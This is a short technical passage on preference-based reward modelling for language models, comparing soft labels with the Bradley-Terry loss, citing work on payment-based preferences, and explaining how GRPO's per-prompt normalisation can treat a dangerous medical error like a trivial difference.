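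Rewards that reflect the strength of preferences may not make training faster. Soft labels and ordered thresholds keep the reward gaps on weak pairs small, which could reduce reward variance and slow training if the policy mostly writes responses of similar quality. The plain Bradley-Terry loss widens those gaps wherever annotators agree on which response is better, so the policy is strongly rewarded even for trivial improvements. Razin and colleagues trained their own reward models only with the Bradley-Terry loss, so their experiments don't show how large this effect would be.

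Standard benchmarks can't settle the matter, because they check only the order of the rewards.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, for trade-offs between prompts, maximising the average reward always selects the most preferred model when there are payments for every possible pair of responses. The proof assumes that a $5 payment represents exactly five times as much value as a $1 payment. They also report that training on payments gave better results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than training on choices alone.

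The training algorithm has to preserve these differences between prompts. The original form of GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. As a result, a prompt where responses differ by a dangerous medical error changes the policy about as much as one where they differ by a comma.
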